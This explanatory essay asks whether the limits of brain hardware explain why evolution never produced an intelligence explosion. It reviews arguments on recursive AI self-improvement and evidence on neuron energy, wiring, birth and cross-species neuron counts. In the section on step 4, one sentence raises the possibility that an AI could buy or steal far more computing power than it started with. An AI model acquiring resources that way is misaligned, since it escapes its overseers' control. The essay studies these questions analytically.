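# Why evolution has not produced an intelligence explosion: brain hardware, software and self-improvement

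## The question, the terms and the argument

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines that can design better machines set off a self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. Biology is an obvious place to look for a precedent, because natural selection has been improving brains for more than 500 million years. It has produced octopuses, crows, humans and honeybees that can find their way through mazes, but it has never produced a similar self-reinforcing rise in intelligence.

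One explanation is that a brain consists of cells, fits inside a skull and runs on a limited supply of energy, so its physical makeup may limit how intelligent it can become. Some people conclude that an AI that rewrites its own program could not quickly make itself far more intelligent, because it would still run on the same chips. Whether that follows depends on several separate claims about brains, evolution and computers.

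### Good's definition

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. He introduced it in a paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes at the start. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition, though Vernor Vinge's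 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good describes a single step, from one machine to a better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the repetition that the idea assumes, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including AI research. Repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion, because the series can level off if the gains shrink from one generation to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers named the extra assumption the proportionality thesis, which states that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

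Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. It grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if *k* is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. How explosive a feedback loop is therefore depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes. Without claiming that AI resembles uranium, Yudkowsky uses the pile to distinguish an "intelligence fizzle", in which reinvested gains fade, from a slow "combustion"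 like the growth of the world economy and from a true explosion.

Recent definitions emphasize pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They judge that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for this, though newer systems are probably approaching it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the wider hypothesis of a technological "singularity" but grants that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse it.

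### Hardware, software and the other terms

Hardware is the physical machinery that computes. A computer's hardware consists of chips, memory and power, and a brain's consists of neurons, the wiring between them and the energy that feeds them. Software is whatever can change while the machinery stays the same. For an AI system, this covers algorithms, code and trained weights, which are the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns.

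Hardware and software are harder to separate in a brain than in a computer. Learned skills and knowledge are the closest thing a brain has to software, since a child who learns long division keeps the same skull, roughly the same neurons and the same energy budget. But learning also changes the connections between neurons, so some of the "software" is in the wiring.

Compute is the amount of computation available or used, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes training compute, used to create an AI system, from inference compute, used to run it. Once AI systems do research, a company that reduces the inference compute its systems need gets more research labour out of the chips it already owns. In a software-only intelligence explosion, gains of this kind would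 help AI progress accelerate with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers.

Intelligence is the least exact of the terms. It is roughly the ability to solve problems across many domains, and the domain that matters for Good's loop is the design of better systems. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that if one program is better at chess and another at poker, it is unclear which is the improvement.

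Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. Yampolskiy calls this getting "better at getting better", and much that looks like self-improvement doesn't count. His example is a program that optimises other programs for speed. If it optimises its own code, it might become 20% more efficient. A second pass might add 3%, and after a few more passes nothing is left to gain. Buying more memory doesn't count either, because the system becomes no better at improving itself, but inventing a faster kind of memory would count. Ord uses the term more broadly, to include cases in which people still do nearly all the work and cases in which the gains soon run out.

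Brains evolved by natural selection. Organisms vary, some of the variation passes to their offspring, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Selection favours only fitness, which is an organism's expected reproductive success. Greater intelligence spreads when it raises fitness overall and disappears when it lowers it.

### The hardware argument in five steps

With these terms the inference from brains to computers, the hardware argument for short, runs as follows.

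1. Hardware limits a system's intelligence.
2. Natural selection has improved brains for more than 500 million years without a runaway growth of intelligence.
3. The limits of brain hardware are the best explanation of that record.
4. An AI's software cannot quickly change its hardware either.
5. So software self-improvement alone will not produce an intelligence explosion.

This is a reconstruction. The writers below defend parts of it, and some of them would reject other parts.

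Yampolskiy supports step 1, arguing that the laws of physics limit computation and hence intelligence, though he thinks present technology is probably very far from those limits. Tim Dettmers also starts from the physical reality of computation in his December 2025 blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. The journalist Douglas Fox made the case for steps 1 and 3 as they apply to brains in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011). He reported evidence that physics may keep neurons from forming ever more powerful brains, but one of his main sources, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, expected diminishing returns and doubted there was a hard limit.

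Benthall (2015) defends steps 4 and 5 in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He argues that a system which improves only its algorithms soon reaches the limits of its hardware and data, and must get more of either from outside. He adds that the argument is not decisive.

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, reached much the same conclusion as step 5, but for different reasons. He thinks that a person's surroundings and culture, rather than the brain, hold back intelligence, so he disagrees with step 3. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

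The argument depends mainly on step 3. Nobody in the debate contests the observation in step 2, but it has several possible explanations. Hardware limits may have prevented an intelligence explosion. Selection may also be a slow search that doesn't aim at intelligence in particular, or an explosion may have been impossible because no animal could redesign its own brain. If either of the last two explains the record better, the record gives no special support to a hardware limit on AI. Step 1 might still be true, but its support would have to come from physics and computer science alone.

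Both sides accept the fact on which step 4 rests. Chan and colleagues observe that better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction, while developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. They take this as a reason to expect any explosion to come through software first. In the hardware argument, the same fact is a reason to expect no explosion, because the software has to run on existing chips. The two sides disagree about how much improvement those chips still allow.

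Step 4 is also less secure for one system than for the world as a whole. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could buy or steal access to far more computers than it started with, without anyone building a new chip factory. The system would then have more hardware even though the world's stock of chips had not grown. The software-only case excludes this possibility by definition.

### Three meanings of "bounded by hardware"

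People who call intelligence "bounded by hardware" may be making any of three claims:

- Hardware sets a ceiling: for any given machine there is a level of performance that no software can exceed.
- Hardware sets the speed of improvement: a system gets better only as fast as its hardware does.
- Hardware is the scarcest input at present: a little more of it would help more than a little more of anything else, such as research effort or data.

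A twenty-year-old desktop computer has limited memory and can examine only so many chess positions in three minutes, so there is a limit to how strong any chess program running on it could be. If its owner installs a newer program that judges positions better, the computer plays much stronger chess that same evening on the same hardware, so hardware does not set the speed of improvement. If, in addition, a chip twice as fast running the old program would add less strength than the new program does, then the scarcest input is knowledge of how to write chess programs, rather than hardware.

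In the opposite case, a programmer using the same computer has twenty ideas for a better program, and each takes a week of test games on this machine, the only one she owns. Her program may be far below the ceiling, but hardware limits how fast she can improve it. A second computer would double her rate of testing, whereas another idea would only join the queue. AI researchers call this a compute bottleneck, meaning that more research effort yields little because there is too little hardware to run the experiments.

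The real history of computer chess cannot by itself show which input was scarce, because both grew at once. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduces Felten's account that computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both improved exponentially over more than thirty years, while the Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rose in nearly a straight line. In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, CITP (2018), Felten takes chess as an example of diminishing returns and finds it very plausible that machine design will behave the same way, which would undercut Good's "unquestionably".

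His reading depends partly on how chess skill is measured. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64% at any level of play, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. The chess record cannot settle which of the two better represents "intelligence".

The ceiling claim is the easiest part of the hardware argument to defend but the least useful, because a ceiling prevents an explosion only if it is close. Yudkowsky calls the contrary inference "bounded, therefore harmless" and answers that a supernova is not infinitely hot either. Ord makes the point with growth curves, noting that improvement can accelerate across many orders of magnitude and still flatten out at an upper limit. Step 5 follows from a ceiling only if existing software already gets most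 of what it can out of the hardware. That is a claim about the quality of today's software, and it does not follow from any general law of physics.

The speed claim would support step 5 directly. If a system can improve only as fast as its hardware, and better hardware takes years, then rapid self-improvement through software is impossible. But the old computer running the new chess program is a counterexample to the general claim, so anyone who relies on the claim has to show that AI research is different.

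That leaves scarcity, the subject of much of the present disagreement. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers did not. He guessed, without measurements, that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, and that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. Nine years later, Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence as mixed on whether limited compute would hold back a software-driven explosion. An input that is plentiful when a few thousand people do the research may also run short when millions of AI systems do it.

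### Selection and the minds it produced

The question of why evolution has not produced an intelligence explosion is really two questions, because two different designers might have caused one.

In Good's loop, each better machine takes over the job of designing the next one. Natural selection has produced better brains for half a billion years without itself working faster, because those brains did not take over its job. A cleverer monkey may leave more offspring, but it does not pick their mutations, and the next generation arises in the same way as the last. Limits on neurons could explain why brains stopped improving, but removing those limits would not have let brains design their successors.

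The other designer is the evolved mind. Humans design things on purpose, which raises the question of why they did not start with their own brains. Yudkowsky notes that humans could not reinvest any of the returns on farming, science and computers in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. Yampolskiy remarks that people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but do not understand how it gives rise to their intelligence. Both observations concern access and understanding, so they would hold even if brain tissue were far from its physical limits.

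The two questions need different evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises one of Chollet's claims as the view that self-improving intelligence is impossible because human beings do not recursively improve themselves. That claim is based on the short history of one species. The 500 million years in step 2 do not support it further, because for nearly all of that time no animal could have tried to improve its own intelligence.

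## The physical limits on evolved brains

The best evidence for step 1 of the hardware argument, that hardware limits a system's intelligence, comes from brains. Biologists have measured how much energy a neuron uses, how fast it sends signals and how small it can be before it becomes unreliable. Evolution could make a brain more powerful by adding neurons, connecting them more densely, speeding up their signals, or shrinking them so that more fit into the same space. Each of these changes requires more food or space, or causes more errors. For humans, a bigger brain may also make birth more dangerous.

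### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that most mammals spend 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8%. It gives a figure of 87% for human newborns, while Fox's article in Scientific American gives 65%.

Neuroscientists had usually assumed that larger brains have larger neurons, which each use more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this assumption on mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. She combined published measurements of brain glucose use in awake animals with her own group's neuron counts. The number of neurons varied by a factor of 1,213 across the six species, but glucose use per neuron varied only by a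 factor of 1.4, and this variation did not correlate with neuron size or brain size.

A brain's energy use is roughly proportional to its number of neurons, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, this comes to 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. The human brain uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons, even though gram for gram its tissue uses only about a third as much glucose as a mouse's.

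A person with twice as many neurons and the same body would need 516 more kilocalories a day (86 billion extra neurons at 6 kilocalories per billion). *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (de Bittencourt-Navarrete and Cornélio, 2016) models a 70-kilogram forager who collects 500 kilocalories an hour for five hours, or 2,500 a day. The extra neurons would raise that daily requirement by about a fifth, which would take roughly one more hour of foraging.

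Energy use per neuron differs greatly between parts of the brain. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that contains about 80% of its neurons. Doubling only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would require about 249 more kilocalories a day, or half an hour of the same foraging. Neither amount looks impossible, but the animal has to find the food every day, including in seasons when food is scarce.

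### Feeding time

An hour of foraging yields much less on some diets than on others. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, estimated the yield for 11 species of monkeys and apes by dividing each animal's daily energy needs, calculated from its body mass, by the hours it spends feeding. Larger animals took in more per hour, but the increase was slower than the increase in what their bodies needed. With *H* hours of feeding, a body mass of *M* kilograms and *N* billion neurons, an animal breaks even when

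*H* × 25.35 × *M*^0.526 = 70 × *M*^0.75 + 6 × *N*.

The left side is the energy the animal eats in a day, and the terms on the right are the energy needs of the body and the brain, in that order. Because the body's needs grow faster with mass (exponent 0.75) than the energy eaten does (exponent 0.526), a growing body eventually uses up the surplus that could have fed more neurons. In this model, a primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs no more than 24 kilograms. Ten hours, which the authors treat as the practical maximum, would support 113 billion neurons in an animal of 64 kilograms.

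Gorillas already feed for almost eight hours a day on average, and sometimes for close to ten. A gorilla whose brain made up 2% of its body mass, as a human's does, would need another 122 billion neurons and another 2 hours 12 minutes of feeding a day. Humans on a raw diet like that of other apes would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to support their neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest, probably lifted this limit on brain size for *Homo erectus*.

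The brain with twice as many neurons looks much harder to feed under these assumptions. By the formula, a 70-kilogram person gets about 237 kilocalories per hour of feeding, so supporting the extra neurons would take more than two additional hours of feeding a day, for a total of over 11.

De Bittencourt-Navarrete and Cornélio reject the formula because it comes from animals that eat mostly plants, while early humans also ate meat and fat. Their own model lets foraging yield per hour vary independently of body mass, and yield then matters more than body mass. They calculate that a 70-kilogram human could support 100 billion neurons by foraging for five hours at 500 kilocalories an hour. Their equation gives about six hours, which is still well under ten, because a moderately active body of that size uses nearly 2,500 kilocalories without its brain.

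Their hourly yield is also an assumption, though another model that doesn't include cooking gives a similar figure. *Baboon Feeding Ecology Informs the Dietary Niche of Paranthropus boisei* scales up the diet of young baboons and estimates that an early human relative weighing 34–49 kilograms could have gathered some 9,700 kilojoules in 283 minutes, or about 490 kilocalories an hour.

The two groups also disagree about fire. The earliest evidence of human control of fire that de Bittencourt-Navarrete and Cornélio accept as strong is about 790,000 years old, from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, whereas *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.8 million years ago. They also fed mice raw or cooked beef and found that cooking added no usable energy. The lack of older hearths is weak evidence against earlier fire use, since traces of a campfire seldom last a million years. But in both models a better diet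 supports more neurons, whether it came from cooking or from more productive foraging, so behaviour could raise the energy limit on human brains.

### Wiring and signal speed

Neurons send signals through thin fibres called axons. The brain's grey matter contains the cell bodies and most of the short connections, and white matter consists mainly of long axons that link distant regions. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) reported that white matter grows disproportionately faster than grey matter as brains get larger, because larger brains need longer fibres.

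*Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found, from measurements in 18 species, that white matter volume in monkeys and apes rises roughly as grey matter volume to the power of 1.18. A cortex with ten times as much grey matter would therefore need about 15 times as much white matter. As brains grow, a larger share of each enlargement goes to these cables, which carry signals between neurons but do little computing themselves. The effect is still modest, however, and *Evolution of the human brain* notes that grey matter takes up about the same percentage of the brain in all monkeys and apes.

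Later work casts doubt on the word "universal" in Zhang and Sejnowski's title. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups of mammals and found no single scaling rule. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that the cortex grows much faster with neuron number in rodents than in primates. By its figures, a tenfold increase in neurons multiplies cortical volume by about 45 in rodents and about nine in primates.

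In 2007, the neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that rodent species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, while most neurons in the primate cortex hardly grow with brain size. This is one reason primates can fit more neurons than rodents into a brain of the same size. According to Scientific American, a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, while a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. The 45-kilogram figure is a consequence of how rodent neurons scale, not a law for all brains.

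Even primate brains cannot keep every neuron equally well connected as they grow. They group neurons that do similar work into dense clusters and run relatively few long axons between the clusters. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks the many specialised areas of large brains are largely a way of coping with this shortage of connections, rather than a sign of greater intelligence. Having few long axons may limit intelligence. A 2009 brain-imaging study led by Martijn van den Heuvel found that people with more direct routes between brain regions tended to have higher IQs, though this correlation does not prove that adding long axons would make anyone more intelligent.

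Long axons also cause delays. A signal takes more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. Doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, which uses four times as much energy.

The limits on speed and space then make each other worse. Suppose a brain becomes twice as long, wide and high. Signals now have twice as far to travel, so they must go twice as fast to arrive as promptly as before. Doubling an axon's width raises its signal speed by 40%, so each axon must become four times as wide, which gives it 16 times the cross-section. Because it is also twice as long, it takes up 32 times its former volume, in a brain with only eight times the room. Fox says in Scientific American's *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), a podcast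 about his article, that a million fatter axons push parts of the brain further apart. The axons must then be longer, and therefore thicker still.

Myelin, a fatty sheath around many long axons, makes this problem less severe. In these axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so the same calculation gives an eightfold increase in axon volume, matching the increase in brain volume. But this assumes that the number of long axons stays the same, and a brain with more neurons needs more of them to stay as well connected. In real brains, axons thicken as the brain grows, but too little to cancel the longer delays.

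### Noise in small neurons

Smaller neurons would save space and shorten the distances between cells, but ion channels limit how far neurons can shrink. These channels are protein valves in the cell's outer membrane. When they open, charged atoms flow through and produce the electrical pulse that travels along the axon. The channels are so small that random jostling from heat can open or close them by accident.

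The ion channels in an axon sometimes open by mistake. A large axon has enough channels for these errors to average out, but in a very thin one, a single error can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150–200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites a lower limit of 80–100 nanometres for reliable signalling, so the figure is uncertain by about a factor of two.

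Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but each would take more energy to switch. Greater reliability would therefore require more food, just as greater speed requires more food and space. Shrinking other parts of a neuron causes similar problems. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* suggests, based on calculations, that very small compartments of a cell would not have room for enough mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, to power their own signals.

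The limit on how thin axons can be leaves less room for improvement than any other limit on brains. Laughlin describes the axons in the cortex's grey matter as "pretty close to the physical limit". More food would not make thinner axons reliable unless evolution also changed their ion channels.

### Childbirth

A human baby's head fits tightly through its mother's pelvis, and birth is riskier for humans than for most other primates. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this the obstetrical dilemma. He proposed that walking upright favours a small pelvis while a large-brained baby needs a wide birth canal, and that early birth is the compromise. *Take it to the limit* reports that a newborn human's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% for other primates.

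In *Metabolic hypothesis of human altriciality* (altriciality means being helpless at birth), Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) argue that the mother's metabolism limits the length of pregnancy more than her pelvis does. Live Science's *Why Pregnancy Really Lasts 9 Months* reports their figures. For human babies to be born with brains at 40% of adult size, as chimpanzees are, the pelvis would need to be only about 3 centimetres wider, which is within the range found in women today. The team also found that the extra width would not make walking more tiring. Energy looked like the tighter constraint, because a pregnant woman uses twice her usual amount by the sixth month, and people can typically sustain only 2 to 2.5 times their usual amount.

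Twins, triplets and quadruplets fit this account. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* points out that the more babies a mother carries, the shorter the pregnancy and the lighter each baby, even though each is much too small to fill the birth canal. The paper still treats the canal as a hard limit on the size of any one baby.

Washburn's idea has regained support since then. In *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023) point out that the studies that found no walking penalty were small. They reanalysed 348 trials by 23 women, in which a computer model of the body had estimated the energy used by the hip muscles. Wider hips were associated with higher energy use. Adjusting for weight, height and speed reduced the effect to about a third of its original size, but it remained statistically significant.

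They also argue that walking is only part of the conflict. A larger birth canal raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders, such as prolapse of the womb, while a smaller one makes labour more likely to stall.

The largest study so far supports a trade-off in the size of the birth canal. In *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to measure 31,115 body scans from UK Biobank, a British health database. People with larger birth canals tended to walk more slowly and had a higher risk of hip osteoarthritis, though they had less back pain. These are associations among modern adults, who don't face the same selection as their ancestors did, but the sample is far larger than in the studies that had suggested a larger birth canal has no drawback. The study doesn't show whether the pelvis or the mother's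 energy supply usually determines when a baby is born.

Neither constraint sets a firm limit on adult brain size. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* reconstructed births in australopithecines, early relatives of humans that walked upright. In the simulations, the average mother could not have delivered a baby whose brain was as large a fraction of adult size as a newborn ape's. Birth was therefore already a tight fit when adult brains measured roughly 400–550 cubic centimetres. Adult brains have since grown to about 1,300 cubic centimetres, which was possible because a child's brain does most of its growing after birth. As a result, children are helpless for a long period, during which their parents have to supply the large amount of energy their brains need.

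### How close human brains are to a ceiling

Neanderthals are the best evidence that a brain somewhat larger than the modern average can work. In measurements compiled by de Bittencourt-Navarrete and Cornélio, Neanderthal brains were 1,200–1,500 cubic centimetres and those of *Homo sapiens* 1,250–1,400. Neanderthals lived from about 450,000 to 28,000 years ago, so they were able to give birth to large-brained babies and feed large brains without farms or hospitals. But the top of their range is only about 7% above that of *Homo sapiens*, and they often had heavier bodies. Their skulls therefore show that modern humans are not exactly at the limit on brain size, but not that a brain of twice the volume would have been possible or that Neanderthals were cleverer.

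In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues concluded from a large collection of skulls that the average human brain shrank about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that it shrank because people had come to depend more on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. They objected that the collection included few skulls from the period of the supposed shrinkage, and concluded that human brain size has been roughly stable for the past 300,000 years.

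If DeSilva's group is right, people now have smaller brains than their ancestors did, so present brain size cannot be a physical maximum. A stable brain size would fit a physical limit more easily, but selection could also explain it. Selection stops enlarging a brain once the extra food it needs and the harder births reduce the number of offspring by more than the extra ability increases it, which can happen well before the tissue reaches a physical limit. Brain size over time therefore cannot show whether a larger brain was physically impossible or just not beneficial.

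The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have brains that look nothing alike, yet the circuits behind vision, smell, navigation and memory for events have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same design, it is often because little room for improvement remains. But all these animals have brains made of neurons, so the similarity could only show that the arrangement is a good one for neurons, and another material might still do better.

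### Limits that apply to machines

Some of these limits would apply to any physical computer. Signals take time to travel, wires take up space, switching uses energy and gives off heat, and very small switches become unreliable. Fox makes the comparison with transistors, the switches on a computer chip. When he wrote in 2011, the newest measured 22 nanometres, and he expected transistors to behave unpredictably at about 10 nanometres, where the presence or absence of a single boron atom would matter.

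Machines face the same kinds of limits as brains, but with different numbers. The minimum axon diameter of roughly 100–200 nanometres comes from ion channels, which transistors don't have. Signal speed differs even more. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* reports that the timing of signals between neurons matters to behaviour on a scale of 1–10 milliseconds. A pulse in an optical cable covers 200 metres in about a microsecond, so a machine the size of a large building could pass messages from end to end about a thousand times faster than a brain would need. The delay still matters, because a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 3,000 cycles in that microsecond.

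Other limits exist only because a brain belongs to an animal. It has to grow from an embryo inside a mother who can supply only so much energy, the baby's head has to pass through her pelvis, and afterwards someone has to find food to sustain it. Brains also had to work at every stage of their evolution. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Engineers, by contrast, can abandon a design and start again with different materials. When Fox's article appeared, the LessWrong forum post *link the limits of intelligence* made the point that his argument concerned how intelligent an organism could have evolved to be and did not cover machines made of other materials.

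The limit on the brain's energy use is partly physical and partly biological. Any computer must use some energy, but the human brain's 25-watt budget reflects how much food an ape could gather in a day and still have time to sleep, travel and raise its young. A computer is limited by its power supply and cooling system, and its owner can expand both without redesigning the chips.

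## Whether brain hardware determines intelligence

The limits on brains show that hardware can hold intelligence back, but not how much of the difference in intelligence between two brains comes from hardware. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, so size alone cannot explain why humans are more intelligent. Humans might have more neurons in the parts of the brain that matter for intelligence, which would still be a difference in hardware. Their neurons might also be connected in a way that makes each one more useful. Better organisation of this kind is the closest thing a brain has to a better algorithm, even though it consists of physical wiring.

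If intelligence depends mostly on the number of neurons, brains are evidence that more intelligence requires more hardware. If it depends mostly on how the neurons are organised, the same amount of hardware can support very different levels of intelligence, and a machine might improve a lot without new chips. Comparing animals can distinguish these possibilities only if the animals differ in number of neurons or ability, but not both.

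### Elephants, whales and apes

In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and contained 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number, but 97.5% of these were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but contained only 5.6 billion neurons, while the human cortex contains an average of 16.3 billion. The elephant's cortical grey matter had about 3,700 neurons per milligram, compared with about 21,500 in humans.

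Elephants have good long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that they do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror. Since elephants have larger brains and more neurons than chimpanzees, neither brain size nor the total number of neurons determines intelligence. But elephants also have fewer neurons in the cortex than humans, so they may have less of the kind of intelligence these tests measure either for that reason or because their brains are organised differently.

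The elephant count also led Herculano-Houzel and colleagues to revise their hypothesis that neuron numbers explain intelligence. They had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to an animal's abilities, but by that measure elephants should be far more intelligent than humans. They concluded that the number in the cortex was what mattered, and suggested that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons process signals from its trunk or from very low-pitched calls. This is plausible, but it means that a neuron's contribution to intelligence depends on what it is connected to.

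Brain size relative to body size is no better a guide to intelligence. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body. Humans score 7–8 and African elephants 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

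Whales could be a better test, but researchers disagree about how many neurons they have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has more neurons in the long-finned pilot whale than in any other mammal studied, including humans. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* gives their estimate as over 37 billion. The research group behind that paper had predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale.

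The low figure is an extrapolation from whales' hoofed relatives. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* found that these animals have a highly folded cortex with few neurons, and reasoned that whales probably do too. If the low figure is right, a pilot whale resembles an elephant, with few neurons in a huge cortex. If the high figure is right, it has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human, and neuron count alone cannot explain human intelligence. Even then, comparing its intelligence with a human's would require a fair test for an animal that has no hands and lives in the sea.

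Great apes are closer relatives and easier to test, but humans exceed them in several ways at once. The minke whale paper reports that gorillas and orangutans have about half as many cortical neurons as humans. *Scientific American's The Emergence of Intelligence* reports that a human's cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's one. But the article argues that the amount of cortex only partly explains intelligence, and that a specialised ability to plan rapid sequences of movements came to support language and foresight as well.

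Its evidence comes partly from patients whose strokes had damaged their language areas. Many of them also had trouble making unfamiliar sequences of hand and arm movements, which suggests that language and movement share some machinery. This supports the idea of a common specialisation, but it doesn't show that an ape-sized cortex with differently organised neurons could have supported language.

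The article also uses throwing to show how many more neurons it can take to improve performance by adding neurons alone. If a target is twice as far away, the window in which a thrower can release a stone and still hit it is eight times shorter. Averaging the timing of many unreliable neurons divides the error by only the square root of their number, so the thrower would need 64 times as many neurons. A better method of timing the throw might need far fewer.

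### Crows and parrots

Birds have small brains, but some of them do well on tests that psychologists once thought only primates could pass. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists experiments in which corvids, the family that includes crows, jays and magpies, made new tools, planned for future needs, recognised themselves in mirrors and reasoned about causes. A New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Scrub jays stored food in a compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Magpies tried to remove a coloured mark on their throats that they could see only in a mirror.

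These abilities are less surprising when hardware is measured by neuron count instead of brain size. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds, which include the corvids, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Corvids and parrots also had an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that a macaw, with a brain the size of a walnut, has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, with a brain the size of a lemon.

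Most comparisons between birds and monkeys therefore show that an animal can be intelligent without a large brain, but not that it can be intelligent without many neurons. They even give some support to the hardware view, because an animal with a small brain and high ability turned out to have many neurons. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium also showed more innovative behaviour. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a senior author of the bird study, acknowledged that nobody had yet firmly established the relationship between neuron count and intelligence.

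Comparing crows with great apes comes closer to separating the effect of how neurons are organised from the effect of how many there are. Olkowicz and colleagues describe the cognitive feats of corvids and some parrots as comparable to those of great apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes the same comparison for ravens. But birds have far fewer neurons than apes. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, reports maximum counts of 3.14 billion for parrots and 2.17 billion for songbirds. The songbird maximum is about a quarter of the roughly 8 billion neurons in the cortex of a gorilla or orangutan.

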